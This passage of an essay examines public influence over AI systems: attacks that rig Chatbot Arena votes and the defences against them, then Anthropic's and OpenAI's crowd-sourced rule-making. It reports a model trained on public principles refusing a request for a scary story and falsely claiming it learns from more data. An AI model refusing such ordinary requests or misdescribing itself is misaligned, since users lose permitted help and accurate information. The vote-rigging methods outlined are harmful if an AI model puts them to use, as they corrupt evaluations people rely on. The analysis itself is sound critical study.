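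LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain due to luck, but they don't remove the advantage of finding the version that voters actually like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, writing that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Willison objected that testing several versions gives companies a strong incentive to game the ranking and hides how their other attempts did. Which view is more convincing depends on whether voters reward only better answers or also emoticons, as the Llama 4 battles suggest.

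LMArena also relies on new prompts to defend against developers who tailor models to the site. It says that around 70% of each month's prompts are new and considers them impossible to plan for. This makes it harder to memorise answers, but a chatty style can please voters whatever the prompt.

### Making false votes expensive

Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena's operators about their attack in August 2024, when the site already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote. The two groups then worked together on further defences, including log-ins and tests to tell humans from bots. Huang and colleagues estimated that, without any defences, an attacker's main cost would be about $440 to build the detector. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need to train the detector on a new prompt for each battle, at around $2.20 per battle. Moving a model from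 fifth to fourth would then cost about $40,000.

Another defence compares each person's votes with how people usually vote, and flags anyone whose pattern would be very unlikely from an ordinary user. This catches crude attacks but misses attackers who follow the public ranking whenever the model they are targeting isn't in the comparison, because most of their votes look normal. Arena could try to catch them by publishing slightly wrong scores and watching for people whose votes follow the errors, but this would give everyone else a less accurate ranking.

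Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the expected winner. Even their strictest version left the target about six places higher. Like the filters for BlenderBot 3, it would also discard some honest votes.

It may be safer to limit each person's influence. In ordinary Bradley–Terry scoring, someone who votes 300 times has roughly 300 times the influence of someone who votes once. On the Tournesol platform, volunteers compare videos to decide which ones deserve wide recommendation. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, call the platform's principle "one contributor, one unit force". Each contributor can pull a video's score towards their own judgement only up to a fixed maximum force, however many comparisons they make. When everyone pulls equally hard, the score settles at the median, which resists exaggeration.

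A limit per person is useless if one person can open 300 accounts, as voters in the 1999 chess game reportedly could. Tournesol trusts only email addresses from organisations that are unlikely to hand out many fake ones, such as the World Health Organization, and excludes Gmail. Hoang and colleagues admit that this doesn't rule out fake accounts and shuts out most potential contributors. They added a system that lets trusted members vouch for others.

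Arena would lose much of its value if it were this strict, because its appeal is that millions of people bring their own questions. Huang and colleagues note that a known panel of raters is easier to control but less like real users. Some people may also ask different questions if they have to log in and are no longer anonymous.

### Whether anyone has rigged it

In January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, and no large-scale vote rigging seems to have become public since. This is weak reassurance, because the most careful attackers in the simulations cast votes that looked ordinary.

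The motive for rigging votes has grown since then. Castle, which sells bot protection, points out in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* that some betting markets settle bets using crowdsourced rankings. A bettor could therefore profit from rigging without any connection to an AI developer. Traders had put about $1.95 million into bets on November 2026's best AI model, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*.

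A small number of votes can decide such bets. In the September ranking, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 from about 72,000 votes. By a rough calculation, 500 extra wins would have brought Opus level. Both scores had margins of error of four or five points, so a careful reader would call it a tie, but a bet on first place has to be settled in favor of one model.

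Arena's paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, and investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena's customers include AI developers, so it now earns money from companies it ranks. Arena has also added an alignment ranking, based on whether models do things nobody asked for or falsely claim to have finished a task.

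The rules for entering models are stricter than in 2025. A developer that wants a launch score for a model it is previewing on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) provides for removing the model if the two differ. That policy, from April, still let developers choose the standing instructions their public models received on the site. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* drops that permission. Scores based on pre-release votes remain "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. These rules should prevent another case like Llama 4, but developers can still test many versions privately and release the one that voters like best.

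## Public votes on an AI system's written rules

Chatbot Arena's voters influence AI models only because developers want to rank highly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) tried a more direct method by letting about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that a few developers set these systems' values with little public input, and that the company wanted to explore a more democratic process.

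In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's constitutional AI method to train one model on the public's list of principles and another on Anthropic's own. The second model comes closest to single-operator control, although the operator was a company rather than one person.

### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people interested in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of ChatGPT don't read about it or discuss it.

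Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform that shows people one short statement at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can add their own for others to vote on. Huang and colleagues let people add a statement only after they had cast 30 votes, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers also wrote 21 starting statements, because people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to suggest. Seven of these came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution.

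Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and anything hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant, and reworded some statements to keep them, which left 275. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That made sense in 2023, but the agents in the AI Village can send emails, so whether such an agent should report a crime is now a good question for a public vote.

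The researchers scored the remaining statements by how well they did across different groups of voters. They took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two lists were similar. Three people then merged overlapping statements, and the team turned the results into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

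The final list had 75 principles and shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than warned against bad behaviour.

Merging similar statements kept popular ideas from counting several times, but it also discarded evidence of what people cared about most. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted every principle equally. "Choose the response that is least scary" therefore counted as much as "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible".

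### How Polis scores agreement across groups

Polis keeps a table of votes, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, to place everyone on a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together. Polis then groups the people on the map by k-means clustering. This method starts with provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

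Huang and colleagues found two groups and used them to calculate each statement's "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

With more groups, the formula multiplies all their shares together. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) relates this to bridging, the practice of promoting posts that appeal to people in different groups.

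Suppose 700 people are in group 1 and 300 in group 2, and they vote on four possible rules for a chatbot.

| Rule | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never discuss religion | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| Keep answers short | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Describe images for blind users | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 |
| Don't lie | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 0.77 |

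A plain majority would adopt all four rules and rank the ban on religion second. Under group-aware consensus, the ban comes last because group 2 rejects it. Only the rule against lying passes the 0.723 cut-off used in Anthropic's experiment.

A majority was far from enough to approve a rule in Anthropic's process, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. Even if everyone in one group agreed with a rule, at least 72.3% of the other group had to agree too. Each group could therefore block rules it disliked.

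A minority can block rules by itself, but it can't pass a rule it needs without broad support from people who may not care about it. In the table, 50 of the 1,000 people are blind, and all of them want image descriptions. Half of the others agree and the rest vote "pass", so the rule wins a bare majority but fails the cut-off. It would fail even if the blind participants formed their own group, because the score would be 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

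In the real vote, a principle about accommodating people with disabilities passed, presumably because many people without disabilities supported it. Starting statements about prioritising marginalised communities and respecting non-Western perspectives didn't make the final list. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, has four principles about people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds. The voters were all American and had little reason to insist on such principles, and the people the principles would protect couldn't vote.

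### How much depends on the groups

The scores also depend on how many groups Polis finds. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.72 with two groups but only 0.44 with five. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a simpler score, the lowest level of agreement in any group, which would be 85% in both cases. The paper also groups people by characteristics such as age, religion and political party instead of by how they vote on statements.

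Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the software always divides participants into two to five groups, however much they agree. Each round of clustering also starts from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch in 112 conversations, the number of groups matched the number Polis had reported in only 70.

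Huang and colleagues published their votes and calculations, so other researchers can check their two groups. The groups contain 708 and 386 people, a total of 92 more than the paper's 1,002 participants. The average participant voted on at most about 14% of the 275 statements, so the map was calculated from a table of votes that is mostly empty.

Polis doesn't show all statements equally often either. According to Gelauff, from 2018 until early 2025 its formula for choosing the next statement strongly favoured statements that people agreed with. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement had 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one with unanimous disagreement. If Anthropic's modified version kept this formula, a statement that did badly with its first few voters had little chance to recover.

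Trolls could exploit the groups too. If 30 people disagreed with everything and the software put them in a group of their own, every statement's score would fall to almost zero. In a plain majority count, 30 votes out of 1,000 would make little difference. Anthropic's recruited panel made such a campaign unlikely, but Polis normally identifies people by a browser cookie, and anyone who deletes it can vote again as a new person.

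### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained the two models with the same data and settings, changing only the constitution. The table shows the models' results. The last two rows give scores from people who compared the models' answers, on a scale where Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, scores zero.

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
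| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules made no real difference to ability or helpfulness. The paper also calls the models equivalent in harmlessness, but Anthropic's model scored 22 points higher, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A gap of that size means people would prefer Anthropic's model on harmlessness about 53% of the time.

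The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The categories include age, gender and race, and the gap was largest for disability. This fits the public's principle about disability, but the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the gap could be chance. The lists also differed in length, repetition and tone. To find out whether public input itself reduced bias, Anthropic's staff would have to write a list in the same style as the public's and train a third model on it.

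The model trained on the public's rules was slightly worse at reflecting the public's opinions. On a test based on US opinion surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to take sides more often, in line with the principles about objectivity.

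Some principles had effects that voters probably didn't intend. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and Anthropic's wrote one. The refusal fits the principle about being "least scary", but people who voted for that may have been thinking of a menacing AI, not ghost stories. Another principle favoured answers that showed "learning from mistakes". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered "Absolutely!" and said it got smarter with more data. Anthropic's model correctly answered that it didn't learn from its conversations.

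The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the prompts don't show how often such differences occur. Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle.

### Why people seemed to agree

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes, but their suggestion that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides seems too optimistic. People readily agree with short, general statements, such as that an AI should be respectful. In Gelauff's collection, 82% of statements with enough votes drew more agreement than disagreement, whatever the subject.

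The selection rule also left out questions that divided the groups. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution doesn't address which should come first. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles that were included. People agreed that a chatbot should avoid hate speech and also that it should converse "without filter", but they never voted on which matters more.

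### OpenAI's rankings and the Model Spec

OpenAI avoided some of this vagueness by asking about particular answers. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could write in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

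OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty and fairness. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences. The model might have agreed with people almost as often without the Spec, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison that would test this.

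Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. The company adopted some and put off or rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two summaries of the announcement, describe the same main decisions:

| What participants wanted | Decision | Reason |
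|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and safeguards |

OpenAI had a good reason for rejecting tailored political content. A person who ranks four answers can judge whether one is useful, but can't see what happens when a campaign generates a million such messages. Users who rated GPT-4o had the same difficulty. OpenAI's review also considered whether a model could reliably work out what a user intended.

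Still, of the changes in the table, OpenAI adopted only the one that fitted its existing policy. OpenAI says it was less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed that the proposals matched what they had asked for.

### The 2026 follow-up

OpenAI returned to the same participants' answers in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 prompts in *CoVal*. Participants had rated prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Each participant could also add criteria, which only that participant rated.

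The full collection keeps criteria that contradict each other. To score an answer, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 has a weight of 10 × 1 = 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). This is harmless in a research dataset, but if the scores controlled a chatbot, people would have a reason to exaggerate their ratings.

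A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full collection was that the response include no religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was that it include Islamic context. Both are missing from the shorter version, which Hitzig and colleagues say often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants, much as averaging preferences favours the majority.

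Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people. The higher-scoring answer matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predict the crowd's average preference much better than any one person's. The researchers offer the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and stress that the criteria represent participants' views, not OpenAI's.

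### Whether the public is in control

Anthropic's participants read that researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and the resulting model did behave differently, so the participants had real influence. But the organisers decided who could vote, which suggestions others saw, how much agreement a rule needed and how to word it. Like BeeMe's go-betweens, they stood between the crowd and the agent. They did publish the votes and many of their edits, so outsiders can check their work.

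Much of this discretion is hard to avoid, because somebody has to remove spam and merge duplicates. Gelauff found that organisers of Polis conversations rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall. Huang and colleagues tried to limit their own influence by setting moderation criteria in advance and having several people merge statements independently. They also doubt that their starting statements made much difference, since these were a small part of the final 275.

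OpenAI's process leaves the company with more power, because the public's answers are only one input to a decision. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The company argues that it needs reviewers with different expertise because nobody can keep all of a model's behaviour, training and consequences in mind. It also says that publishing the Spec lets outsiders criticise it, and that public feedback has led to many changes.

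These are good reasons for expert review, but they don't make the process public control. A crowd controls an agent only if its decision stands even when the organiser would have preferred something else. Microsoft didn't meet that condition when it deleted the votes for giving away the queen. OpenAI kept the right to refuse from the start, so it would be more accurate to call its process a consultation.

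A company could give up some of this power without adopting every popular idea. It could let an outside body choose the participants and moderate their suggestions, and it could ask the participants to approve the final wording. It could also list in advance the safety reasons it may use to reject a result, so that it couldn't invent new ones after seeing the votes.
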